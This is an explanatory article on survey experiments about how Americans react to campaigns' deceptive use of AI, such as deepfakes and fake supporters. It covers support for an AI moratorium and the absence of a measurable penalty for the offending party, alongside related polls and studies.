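# How Americans react to deceptive AI in election campaigns: more support for halting AI, little penalty for the party

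## What did the researchers ask, and how did they test it?

Election campaigns use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as drafting emails and planning which doors volunteers knock on, and some have used it to fake recordings of their opponents. Voters dislike the fakery, and they could blame either the party responsible, which would give it a reason to stop, or AI itself, which would leave the party no worse off.

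In 2024, political scientist Andreas Jungherr (University of Bamberg), Adrian Rauchfleisch (National Taiwan University) and Alexander Wuttke (LMU Munich) ran one survey and two experiments with 7,635 Americans to study how people react to deceptive AI in election campaigns. Reading about deceptive AI raised support for halting AI development, though not in every group, and ratings of the party responsible did not measurably fall.

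*Deceptive uses of Artificial Intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) first reported the results in August 2024 as a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. The researchers retitled and revised it in May 2025. The final version, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026), appeared in the journal *Political Communication*. All versions use the same data, but the policy conclusions changed between versions.

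The researchers chose the United States because its campaigns tend to adopt new technology early and because AI was already prominent in American news and policy debate. They also call the country a special case because its partisan divide is unusually strong, so voters elsewhere may react differently.

### Three uses of AI, and a chain of reactions

Jungherr and colleagues analyzed 3,333 news articles on AI in US elections and found that about 64% discussed deceptive uses, while about 9% discussed how AI might help with a campaign's internal work or its contact with voters. They also searched journalism and academic research for documented uses and sorted them by purpose.

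Campaign operations are internal uses of AI, such as transcribing meetings. Voter outreach means choosing which voters to contact and testing or tailoring messages to them, for example with an ad that changes with the viewer's interests. Deception means using AI to mislead, impersonate someone or hide who is speaking. Its best-known form is the deepfake, a synthetic image, video or recording that convincingly shows a person doing or saying something they never did or said. Another form is astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support, for example with posts made to look as if they come from ordinary supporters.

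Jungherr and colleagues based their predictions about public opinion on norms, the shared and often unspoken expectations about how a campaign should behave. Earlier research had found that very negative or uncivil campaigning can reduce support for a candidate, and they reasoned that uses of AI that violate norms would have the same effect. They expected people to react strongly against deception, have mixed feelings about outreach and object little to operations.

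The theory predicts that people who perceive a norm violation will also rate the party lower, trust the fairness of elections less, feel less in control of their own lives and want tighter rules on AI. The researchers expect the last two effects because they argue that people judge a new technology by its famous cases, so a fake campaign video could affect views of AI in unrelated areas such as medicine. For example, Barack Obama's campaigns came to stand for the democratic promise of the internet, and Cambridge Analytica, the data firm notorious for its part in the Brexit and Trump campaigns, for its dangers. The Cambridge Analytica case also fed demands for regulation well outside elections.

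People often judge information by whether it suits their own side, which is called motivated reasoning. The theory therefore predicts that opponents and independents will react more strongly to a party's deceptive use of AI than its own supporters will. The researchers still expected the party to face a penalty, but they did not find one.

Jungherr and colleagues preregistered all three studies, meaning they publicly filed their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. This makes it hard to present a chance pattern as a prediction or to leave out a prediction that failed. They report no departures from the plans, and their appendix lists every hypothesis with its outcome.

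### Study 1: rating fifteen campaign tasks

The first study was an ordinary survey. In April 2024, the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,199 members of its online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and education to match the American adult population. (The journal article gives the dates as April 4 to 7, the preprint as April 4 to 17.) The final sample leaves out 52 people who failed at least two of the three attention checks.

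Respondents read short descriptions of things campaigns do with AI. There were fifteen in all, five per category:

| Category | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Campaign operations | Writing emails, speeches and policy papers; transcribing meetings and broadcasts; planning volunteers' walking routes; making funny fantasy pictures of the candidate; running lifelike digital characters that chat with website visitors |
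| Voter outreach | Testing messages on simulated focus groups; predicting which voters are worth contacting; finding likely donors; tailoring ads; tailoring emails and call scripts |
| Deception | Robocalls that pose as the candidate or a volunteer; deepfakes that flatter the candidate; deepfakes that discredit an opponent; social media posts by fake supporters; messages to journalists from fake supporters |

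According to the methods section, each person rated nine tasks, three drawn at random from each category, but the appendix reports 7,194 ratings, exactly six for each of the 1,199 respondents. Each task has between 443 and 508 ratings, about what two draws from each category would produce. The discrepancy hardly matters for the averages, since every task still has several hundred ratings.

For each task, people rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). One statement was that the use worried them a lot. Another measured norm violation: "this AI use is not how political campaigns should act." The other two were about whether the use would make politics more interesting and whether it would get more voters involved. Because each person rated several tasks, the statistical model gives every respondent and every task a separate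 baseline, so that several negative ratings from one generally pessimistic person do not count as independent evidence.

The researchers grouped the tasks themselves, and a few placements are debatable. They classed a chatty digital character that looks and sounds real as an internal operation, although a visitor might well feel fooled by it. The wording is also slightly slanted. Several operations descriptions mention savings in time or money, and the one about attack deepfakes adds that they often deceive "even discerning viewers."

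Some evidence suggests that respondents made similar distinctions unprompted. Respondents also described, in an open text box, what risks each use posed for society. Jungherr and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, sort the answers, and checked 50 of its decisions on each of two themes by hand. Its decisions matched the human coders' in 94% of cases for one theme and in all 50 for the other. The odds that an answer mentioned deception were about three times as high for the deception tasks as for the rest. Answers about outreach mentioned voters losing their ability to choose freely more often, though the gap was smaller.

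### Study 2: four groups, three texts

A survey of this kind records what people think of a practice once someone describes it to them, but it cannot show whether learning about the practice changes their other views. To test that, the researchers ran an experiment. In June 2024 they recruited 1,985 people through Prolific, an online service that supplies research participants, using quotas to make the sample resemble the electorate. In the appendix, they describe the match as "somewhat successful."

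They assigned these people at random to four groups of nearly equal size. Three groups read a short text about AI in campaigns. The other 497 people, the control group, answered the same questions without reading anything. Because the assignment was random, a difference between groups that is too large to be due to chance is an effect of the text.

All three texts open by stating that candidates from every party, including Republicans, Democrats and third parties, use AI. They then diverge:

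- The deception text is about videos that show opposing candidates in invented scenes, for instance making controversial statements or behaving questionably. It describes the videos as often captivating and sometimes widely watched, especially among people whom parties struggle to reach, and then stresses that they are pure fiction.
- The operations text is about automatically written emails, speeches and policy papers, and about the money and volunteer hours this saves. It adds that the savings help poorer campaigns most.
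- The outreach text describes messages built from consumer data, online activity and voting records. A young parent might hear about education reform, and a city dweller who likes technology about innovation.

The deception text covers only one kind of deceptive use, the attack deepfake. It does not mention robocalls or fake supporters, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about them. The other two texts read rather like advertisements, so a gap between the deception and operations groups could partly reflect the pleasant tone of the operations text as well as the unpleasantness of deception. Comparing the deception group with the control group is therefore a cleaner test of how people react to deception.

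Afterwards, everyone answered questions about campaigns, elections, parties and AI. The item on norm violation had changed since Study 1 and was now about whether "using AI" in general is not how campaigns should act, without mentioning the particular use in the text.

The headline result comes from a yes-or-no question about whether respondents agreed that the development, training and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately and be forbidden for the time being. The researchers modeled the wording on a public call for an AI moratorium. The proposal is drastic because it covers use as well as development, applies to every field and sets no end date. It also leaves respondents to decide which systems count as powerful. In Study 2, respondents also rated nearly the same statement on a 7-point scale, as one of three items in an index of support for stricter AI regulation.

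People rated their opinion of the Republicans, the Democrats and political parties in general from 1 (very unfavorable) to 7 (very favorable). This measure of party favorability shows how people feel about a party, which is not the same as how they would vote.

### Study 3: naming the party

Study 2 could not test whether voters punish an offender, because its texts accuse everyone. A reader who believes that both parties fake videos has no reason to mark down one of them in particular. Study 3, also run on Prolific in late June 2024, put a name to the culprit. It had separate samples of 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 Independents. (The appendix tables swap the last two figures.)

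Participants in each sample were again randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group read about recent reports that Democratic candidates were making AI videos of their opponents. Another read the same text about Republican candidates, and the control group read nothing. The text matched the deception text of Study 2 almost word for word, except for the party's name and the mention of recent reports. Participants answered a shorter selection of the same questions, including the moratorium question and the ratings of both parties.

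This gives nine groups of roughly 500 people. The researchers could compare how Democrats and Republicans react to deception by their own party and by the other party. They could also see how Independents react, who have less loyalty to either party.

Both experiments checked whether participants had understood what they read. In Study 2, about 75% of the deception group picked the right description of their text, compared with 95% of the operations group and 72% of the outreach group. Most of the wrong answers in the deception and outreach groups were "AI-Assisted Campaign Management," probably because that description was vague enough to fit almost anything. Comprehension was better overall in Study 3, where 85% to 92% identified the content and 91% to 97% named the right party. Inattention would tend to shrink the measured effects, and it is a more plausible concern for Study 2 than for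 Study 3. The flat party ratings in Study 3 are hard to explain by readers missing which party was responsible.

### Which comparisons the design allows

The papers report most estimates with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that if someone repeated the study many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. With around 500 people per group, the interval extends about 6 percentage points to either side of an estimated change in support for the moratorium. For party favorability, it extends 0.15 to 0.2 points to either side on the 7-point scale. The experiments could easily miss effects smaller than these margins.

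A larger gap in the design is that no one in either experiment read about deception without AI, such as a misleadingly edited clip or a staged scene with an actor. Study 2 had one text on deceptive uses of AI, two on non-deceptive uses, and a control group that read nothing. The effect of the AI therefore cannot be separated from the effect of the deception. If party ratings hold steady, that may be because voters excuse AI deception in particular, or because they would tolerate any dirty trick in a polarized country. Similarly, a forgery made without AI would surely provoke some of the same sense that a norm had been violated.

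The experiment can also test only part of the proposed causal chain. The researchers randomized what people read, then measured perceived norm violation along with the other outcomes. They can show that the deception text changes both perceived norm violation and support for a moratorium, but the group comparisons do not establish that the first change causes the second.

The researchers did not try to make Study 3's samples representative of all Democrats, Republicans or Independents. Comparisons within each sample are still fair because participants were randomly assigned to groups. But the raw percentages, such as the share of Republicans in the control group who want AI halted, describe Prolific users in June 2024, and a national poll could well produce different results.

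## How strongly do people object to deceptive AI campaigning, and does it make them want AI halted?

Respondents in Study 1 disliked most uses of AI in campaigns, and they disliked deception most. Between 69% and 76% worried about each deceptive task, while 50% worried about planning volunteers' walking routes, the least worrying of the fifteen tasks. The table shows the share of ratings above the midpoint of the 7-point scale for worry and for norm violation (agreement that campaigns should not act this way).

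| Task | Category | Worry | Norm violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social media posts by fake supporters | Deception | 76% | 70% |
| Deepfakes that flatter the candidate | Deception | 72% | 69% |
| Deepfakes that discredit an opponent | Deception | 72% | 68% |
| Robocalls that pose as the candidate or a volunteer | Deception | 69% | 64% |
| Messages to journalists from fake supporters | Deception | 69% | 64% |
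| Lifelike digital characters that chat with voters | Operations | 68% | 64% |
| Tailored ads | Outreach | 64% | 58% |
| Writing emails, speeches and policy papers | Operations | 63% | 55% |
| Tailored emails and call scripts | Outreach | 61% | 59% |
| Simulated focus groups | Outreach | 61% | 55% |
| Finding likely donors | Outreach | 58% | 55% |
| Funny fantasy pictures of the candidate | Operations | 56% | 57% |
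| Predicting which voters to contact | Outreach | 56% | 56% |
| Transcribing meetings and broadcasts | Operations | 54% | 53% |
| Planning volunteers' walking routes | Operations | 50% | 48% |

Fake supporters on social media worried more people than attack deepfakes did, although both experiments used attack deepfakes as their only example of deception. Respondents objected to flattering deepfakes about as much as to attack deepfakes, which suggests they mind the fabrication itself and not only the attack.

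The categories overlap in how much they worry people. Jungherr and colleagues class digital characters that chat with people as operations, but 68% of respondents worried about them. Their average worry score (5.24) was almost the same as for fake messages to journalists (5.23). AI-written emails and speeches worried 63%, far more than transcription or route planning. People seem uneasy when AI speaks for a campaign, even if nobody has lied to them.

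Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that deceptive tasks scored on average 0.50 points higher on worry than outreach tasks (95% interval 0.28 to 0.72) and 0.57 points higher than operations tasks. The gaps in norm violation were slightly smaller, at 0.43 and 0.46 points.

Respondents' general views of AI mattered about as much. The survey included a 7-point scale of perceived AI risks, covering job losses, military escalation and threats to humanity. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.51 points more worry about a campaign task, so some of the worry in the table is probably about AI in general.

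### What reading about AI did to worry

In Study 2, people who read about deceptive AI gave an average worry score of 5.70, compared with 4.96 in the control group. Their average rating of norm violation was also higher, at 5.82 compared with 5.17. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The other two texts had the opposite effect. Worry averaged 4.35 after the operations text and 4.41 after the outreach text, more than half a point below the control group. Ratings of norm violation were lower still relative to the control group, at 4.41 and 4.20. The control group answered questions about AI in campaigns without reading about any particular use, and many of its members probably already had some deception in mind. The favorable tone of the two texts may also explain part of the drop.

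In their published charts, Jungherr and colleagues compared the other groups with the deception group, so the largest gaps combine alarm about deception with reassurance about outreach. For example, the gap in norm violation between deception and outreach is 1.62 points, of which deception alone accounts for 0.65.

People who had read about deception saw more potential for AI to interest and engage voters, rating it 0.29 points higher than the control group did. The researchers had predicted a lower rating, like the one respondents gave deceptive tasks in Study 1. In Study 3, the rating also rose significantly in five of six comparisons. This is probably because the text described the fake videos as captivating, so readers apparently concluded that the tactic was effective as well as wrong.

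### The moratorium result

Support for the moratorium was 29% in the control group and 38% in the deception group, a difference of 9 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 15).

Out of 100 people in this sample, 29 would support the moratorium without reading the text about deceptive AI, and 38 would support it after reading the text. On balance, the text changed about one answer in eleven, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as one in 33 or as high as one in seven. Most people who read the text (62%) still rejected a moratorium.

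The comparisons with the other two texts are less clear. Support was 7 points higher after the deception text than after the outreach text (p = .024) and 6 points higher than after the operations text (p = .062). A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the texts made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05, so the 6-point gap is not significant by that standard. Reading about any use of AI in campaigns may raise support for a moratorium a little, but the estimates suggest this would account for only 2 or 3 of the 9 points.

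Support for regulation rose most where it concerned elections. One index combined three proposals:

- State regulators should limit how parties and candidates use AI.
- Online platforms should restrict AI in political content and ads.
- Platforms should ban parties and candidates that repeatedly publish content made or manipulated with AI.

The deception group scored 0.61 points higher on this index than the control group (interval 0.39 to 0.82). It also scored 0.20 points higher on the index of stricter regulation for AI in general, but that difference narrowly missed significance (p = .058).

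These outcomes use different scales, but dividing each change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, makes them roughly comparable. The deception text raised support for oversight of elections by about 0.33 standard deviations, nearly twice the increase for the moratorium (0.19). Support for general regulation rose by about 0.12.

The index of support for general AI regulation includes nearly the same moratorium proposal, yet its result was weak. Across all four groups, that item averaged 3.16, below the midpoint of 4. The two results are compatible because the interval for the index (-0.01 to 0.41) allows for a modest increase. But the evidence that deceptive AI raises support for stricter regulation is stronger for AI in elections than for AI in general.

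People in the deception group also leaned 0.23 points more towards safety than the control group did when choosing between safety and innovation as the focus of AI regulation (p = .031). This is weaker evidence than the moratorium result. The researchers compared the two groups on twelve outcomes, so a p-value just under .05 could easily be luck. The moratorium result (p = .002) would remain statistically significant even after a strict correction for twelve tests, but the safety result would not.

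### Does Study 3 corroborate it?

Jungherr and colleagues write in the journal article that Study 3 corroborates these findings, but the results in the appendix are more mixed. The table shows support for the moratorium in each control group and the change, in percentage points, among people who read about deception by one of the parties. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Sample | Control group | After Republican deception | After Democratic deception |
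| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 28% | +12 (6 to 18) | +7 (1 to 12) |
| Independents | 34% | +4 (-1 to 10) | +3 (-3 to 9) |
| Republicans | 39% | 0 (-6 to 6) | +5 (-1 to 11) |

Support for a moratorium on AI rose significantly only among Democrats, who started from the lowest level. After reading about Republican deception, about 40% of Democrats favored a moratorium, roughly the same share as among Republicans who had read nothing.

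The other results do not show that there was no effect. Five of the six estimates are positive, and their simple average is about 5 points, which is within the range that Study 2 allows. Study 3 therefore suggests an increase, probably smaller than 9 points, but leaves open whether it extends much beyond Democrats. It also does not firmly establish that the parties differ, because the appendix analyzes each sample separately, and a change can be significant in one group but not in another even when both respond alike.

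Worry depended more clearly on whether the deceptive party was people's own. Among Democrats, it rose by 1.02 points after Republican deception and 0.68 after Democratic deception. Among Republicans, it rose by 0.43 points after Democratic deception but hardly moved (0.06) after Republican deception. Motivated reasoning predicts this pattern, although Republicans saw slightly more norm violation after reading about their own side's deception (0.23 points, p = .048).

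Independents' worry rose by 0.70 and 0.59 points and their sense that norms had been violated by 0.62 and 0.50, yet their support for a moratorium barely changed. So if disapproval of deceptive campaigning leads people to want AI halted, the link is weak.

Jungherr and colleagues' conclusion about safety and innovation contradicts one of their own results. Answers run from 1 (strong focus on safety) to 7 (strong focus on innovation), so a negative change is a move towards safety. Among people who read about Republican deception, Democrats moved by -0.28 points, as the researchers predicted, but Republicans moved by +0.27 points, a significant change towards innovation (p = .012). The paper nevertheless lists the hypothesis that these Republicans would prioritize safety as supported. Republicans may have been defending a tool they had just seen linked to their party, or the result may be due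 to chance. The other four changes on this question were not significant.

### Why a campaign video might count against all AI

Jungherr and colleagues attribute the spillover to exemplars, psychologists' term for the well-known cases people use to judge a new technology. Few people have much direct knowledge of what AI can do, and election campaigns get intense news coverage, so a vivid campaign case can become the example they think of when asked about AI in general.

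In the researchers' count of news articles, those that discussed deception outnumbered those on operations or outreach by about seven to one, which supports the first step of this account. Anyone who learned about campaign AI from the news would know of many more deceptive examples than harmless ones. That may be why the control group in Study 2 was more worried than the people who had just read about AI-written emails. This coverage also means that the experiment added one more example to those people already knew, so the 9 points would not include any effect of earlier coverage.

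Evidence for the later steps is weaker. The deception group agreed more strongly than the control group, by 0.28 points (p = .008), that AI makes it harder to reach well-informed decisions and that people risk losing control over their lives. The researchers take this as a sign that people use political cases as a shortcut for judging AI's place in daily life. But the deception group did not score significantly higher than the outreach group (p = .051) or the operations group (p = .289), so reading about any campaign use of AI may make people feel less in control.

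Nobody asked respondents which cases they had in mind when they answered the moratorium question. The deception text may have made them more anxious about AI in general, and a story about criminals cloning a relative's voice might have done the same. The experiments also measured opinions only once, minutes after people had read a short text. The effect could fade within days. The researchers point out that it could also be larger outside a survey, because real voters may see the videos themselves, hear about them repeatedly and discuss them with friends.

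### Support for halting or regulating AI in 2025 and 2026

Later polls have found much more support for a pause than the 29% in Study 2's control group, but they asked a milder question. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults from July and August 2025, in which 67% favored pausing work on AI that could do most tasks better than people until the government adopts stricter rules. The idea was opposed by 16%, and 17% were unsure. The question attributed the idea to "some experts." Study 2's question, from 2024, was broader, mentioned no condition for lifting the ban and had no "not sure" option, so the gap between 29% and 67% is poor evidence that opinion changed in a year.

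Other polls whose questions included conditions or limits found similar majorities. In the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, but its result is close to Verasight's. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (September 2026) reported about the same level of support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

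Support for a ban on AI can depend more on the alternative offered than on anything respondents read in the 2024 experiments. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Given a choice between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's, and 66% chose the standards. The alternative also mattered in a question about local data centers, where the wording of the ban stayed the same. Support for banning a data center was 57% when the alternative was building one under no AI-specific rules and 38% when the alternative included safeguards, a 19-point difference that is twice the size of the moratorium effect in Study 2.

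Jungherr and colleagues asked people whether they supported the moratorium without offering a milder policy as an alternative. Some of those who said yes after reading about fake videos may have wanted AI controlled rather than halted, and chosen the only option available. Support for election rules rose more than support for the moratorium, which fits this interpretation.

Polls from autumn 2026 also show more support for slowing and supervising AI than for stopping it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A September 2026 CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow AI development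 but not stop it.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself becoming a threat. Deceptive campaigning is an example of humans using AI to harm others.

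In a December 2025 experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between invented proposals for regulating AI. Each person saw nine pairs and picked one proposal from each. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, forces people to make trade-offs and shows how much each feature affects their choices.

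People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The other two features each made about a quarter as much difference. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China. American respondents also preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

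The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, thought its consequences were unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally. Left-right ideology made no difference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear energy, where opinion on regulation has responded strongly to perceived risks and prominent events, as the exemplar account would broadly predict. Their evidence on perceived risk compares different people, so it cannot establish that raising someone's sense of risk changes the policy they want. The proposals covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare but not in elections, and none would have halted AI development.

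## Does the party that uses deceptive AI lose support?

In Study 3, Jungherr and colleagues tested whether people who read about a named party's deceptive use of AI would rate that party less favorably than a control group did. No group of voters rated it measurably lower.

The table shows the offending party's average favorability rating (on the 7-point scale) in the control group and the change among people who read about its deception.

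| Who gave the rating | Offending party | Control group | Change | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | Democrats | 5.34 | -0.12 | -0.28 to 0.05 |
| Republicans | Republicans | 5.33 | +0.14 | -0.03 to 0.31 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 1.99 | -0.08 | -0.23 to 0.06 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 2.52 | -0.02 | -0.19 to 0.15 |
| Independents | Republicans | 2.71 | +0.11 | -0.09 to 0.31 |
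| Independents | Democrats | 3.39 | -0.09 | -0.28 to 0.11 |

None of the six changes in party ratings is statistically significant, and their simple average is almost exactly zero. All three samples rated the Democratic Party slightly lower after Democratic deception, while Republicans and Independents rated the Republican Party slightly higher after Republican deception. This difference may be due to chance.

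Study 2 gave a similar result with a text that accused candidates of every party of using deceptive AI. The deception group rated Republicans and Democrats each 0.11 points lower than the control group did (interval -0.29 to 0.06 for both), and parties in general 0.05 points lower.

The only significant change in Study 3's party ratings was that Republicans who read about Republican deception rated the Democrats 0.19 points lower than the control group did (interval -0.36 to -0.03, p = .023). They also rated their own party 0.14 points higher, so the gap between the two parties widened by a third of a point in the Republicans' favor. Perhaps some Republicans took the text as an attack on their side and turned against the Democrats. But Study 3 compared twelve party ratings with the control group, and twelve independent tests will produce at least one p-value below .05 by chance almost half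 the time.

### A labeling error in the appendix

In their appendix, Jungherr and colleagues report the party ratings in both regression tables and a list of hypotheses. For the Democratic and Republican samples, the two differ on which party people were rating and which had deceived. In the list of hypotheses, the fall of 0.19 points appears as Republicans rating Democrats lower because of Democratic deception. That would be a favorability penalty, which would contradict the main finding.

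The regression tables are almost certainly right. The appendix's table of equivalence tests covers only the non-significant results, and its one empty cell is for Republicans rating Democrats after Republican deception, which suggests that this result was significant. The sample averages also support the regression tables. With those tables' labels, the three groups of Republicans give the Democrats an average of 2.45 and their own party 5.40, matching the averages the appendix reports for the whole sample. With the other labels, the averages would be 2.50 and 5.34. The two versions agree for Independents.

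### How large a penalty could the study have missed?

A non-significant result can mean that a text had no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. An equivalence test helps to separate these possibilities by checking whether an effect is smaller than a size fixed in advance as worth caring about. The researchers had set that size in their preregistration at 0.216 standard deviations. Democrats' ratings of their own party show how the test works:

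1. The standard deviation of these ratings was 1.32, so the threshold is about 0.29 points on the 7-point scale.
2. Suppose the true effect were a fall of 0.29 points. A study like this would then find a fall of 0.12 or less only about 2% of the time (p = .022), so a true fall that large is implausible.
3. Suppose instead that the true effect were a rise of 0.29 points. The study would then almost never find a fall of 0.12.
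4. Since the data fit neither supposition, the researchers conclude that the true effect lies somewhere between a fall and a rise of 0.29 points.

All eleven non-significant ratings passed this test. The journal article concludes that no group shifted substantially. That is slightly too strong, because the twelfth rating fell significantly, by 0.19 points, and its interval extends beyond the threshold.

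The standard deviations ranged from about 1.2 to 1.6, depending on who was rating which party. The tests therefore rule out penalties above roughly 0.3 points within each group, but not smaller ones. If the six estimates in the table are independent, their average has a margin of error of about 0.07 points, so a general penalty of even 0.1 points looks unlikely. However, this average weights Democrats, Republicans and Independents equally, as well as the two parties being rated, and those weights might differ in a real election.

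A loss too small for the study to detect could still matter in a close race. If one voter in 200 switches from the offending party to its opponent, the margin moves by one percentage point. An average fall of 0.1 points could mean that one person in ten lowered their rating by one point, which would probably change few votes, or that one in fifty lowered it by five points, which might change many. The appendix does not link the threshold of 0.216 standard deviations to votes, so passing the test does not mean that a penalty would be too small to affect an election.

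Small changes would matter most among Independents. In the control groups, they rated the Democrats only 0.7 points above the Republicans, while Democrats favored their own party by 3.4 points and Republicans favored theirs by 2.8. Independents' ratings are also the least certain, and the data are compatible with a loss of up to 0.28 points for the Democrats among them.

### Why might the ratings have held?

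Jungherr and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning may keep supporters from penalizing their own party. Earlier work on deepfakes supports this idea. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments from fall 2020 with 5,724 respondents. Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, said the results fit a pattern in which people are more likely to doubt a scandal that reflects badly on their own party, whatever the evidence. Some supporters in Study 3 may likewise have doubted the report about their party. The comprehension checks would not have detected this because they tested only whether respondents had understood the text.

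Disbelief cannot be the whole explanation, though. Democrats who read about Democratic deception rated their party about the same, but they became clearly more worried about AI in campaigns and saw more of a norm violation, so many of them seem to have taken the report seriously.

Motivated reasoning also fails to explain why the other two groups did not react more strongly than supporters. Independents' ratings may have stayed steady because many Independents lean towards a party. If those who lean Republican defended the Republicans while those who lean Democratic condemned them, the two reactions would cancel out in the average. The published tables do not list these leaners separately, so we cannot tell whether this happened.

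Opponents may have had little room to lower their ratings. Democrats in the control group rated the Republicans 1.99 on a scale that starts at 1, so many of them could hardly go lower. This explanation is less convincing for Republicans, who rated the Democrats 2.52 and rated them lower after reading about Republican deception. It does not apply to supporters, who rated their own party above 5.

The wording of the texts could explain the result in every group. The texts described deceptive AI use by unnamed "candidates" of a party, without mentioning a specific video, victim or election, so a reader could easily conclude that a few politicians had behaved badly, or that the other party does the same. People also form their opinion of a major party over many years, so one paragraph about a campaign tactic adds little to what they already know. A detailed report about a particular candidate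 might do more damage, at least to that candidate.

### Did people lose confidence in elections instead?

Both experiments also measured how fair people consider elections, by having respondents rate three statements: that elections in the country are conducted fairly, that most campaigns compete fairly, and that campaigns often resort to illegal activities to improve their chances. In Study 2, the deception group scored 0.10 points lower on perceived fairness than the control group, but the difference was not significant (interval -0.28 to 0.08).

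Study 3 found larger falls in two of its three samples. The table shows the change in perceived fairness compared with each sample's control group, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Sample | Control group | After Republican deception | After Democratic deception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 4.19 | -0.21 (-0.38 to -0.04) | -0.16 (-0.33 to 0.01) |
| Independents | 3.48 | -0.15 (-0.32 to 0.03) | -0.23 (-0.40 to -0.05) |
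| Republicans | 3.35 | +0.03 (-0.13 to 0.20) | +0.09 (-0.08 to 0.26) |

Scores fell significantly among Democrats after Republican deception (p = .015) and among Independents after Democratic deception (p = .012), although neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for six comparisons. All four estimates for Democrats and Independents are negative and similar in size, so a modest loss of confidence is more plausible than either p-value alone would suggest. Republicans show no sign of such a loss. Starting with the lowest scores probably doesn't explain this, since Independents started almost as low and their scores still fell.

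Jungherr and colleagues overlook this result in the journal article. They write in its discussion of limitations that they observed no immediate decline in perceived electoral fairness, which is true of Study 2 but not of Study 3. They do warn that repeated violations without consequences could gradually reduce confidence in elections.

Two of the three statements are about how campaigns behave, and someone who has just read about fake videos has an obvious reason to think that campaigns compete less fairly. The declines therefore do not necessarily mean that people doubted the vote count. Independents may have blamed campaigning in general rather than the party named in the text, which may help to explain why their party ratings held steady.

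### Experiments that did find a cost

Other researchers have found that using AI can hurt a campaign, mostly when people rated a candidate or organization they knew nothing else about. In 2024, New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about a thousand people political ads from fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer and some without. According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, people rated the promoted candidate as less trustworthy and less appealing when the ad carried a disclaimer. In attack ads, they were more likely to express negative opinions of the sponsor than of the candidate under attack. Opinions worsened or stayed the same regardless of the fictional candidate's party.

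The researchers tested two disclaimers modeled on state laws. One, based on Michigan's, warned that the video showed speech or conduct that never happened. The other, based on Florida's, disclosed only that the video was made wholly or partly with generative AI. As many as 37% of participants did not recall seeing a disclaimer, so the average effect probably understates how strongly those who noticed one reacted. Scott Brennen, who led the team, summarized the finding in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024): "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI."

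This experiment differs from Study 3 in ways that make a penalty easier to find. Participants watched an ad instead of reading about a practice, and the disclaimer appeared on the ad itself. They also judged a single candidate with no record, so the disclaimer was one of the few things they knew about that person.

The penalty may come from the disclaimer rather than any deception. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a similar test by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, a trade group. Viewers became more skeptical of an ad's message when it carried an AI disclaimer, even if the ad contained no AI-generated content. Consultants who make political ads have an interest in this conclusion, but it is consistent with the university's findings. Candidates could therefore lose trust by disclosing honest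 uses of AI and avoid that loss by hiding deceptive ones.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, two of the researchers behind Study 3, later found a clear penalty in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026). They surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that wanted to talk to people about such issues. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot to do the talking, and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade.

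People rated the organization behind the campaign lower when it used a chatbot, by 0.55 points on a 7-point scale in the United States (interval 0.43 to 0.68) and 0.48 points in the United Kingdom (0.37 to 0.59). These effects are about 0.4 standard deviations, nearly twice the threshold in Study 3's equivalence tests, so Study 3 would very probably have detected a party penalty of that size. Using AI lowered ratings of the organization more than openly trying to persuade people did (0.38 and 0.40 points). In both countries, the penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky.

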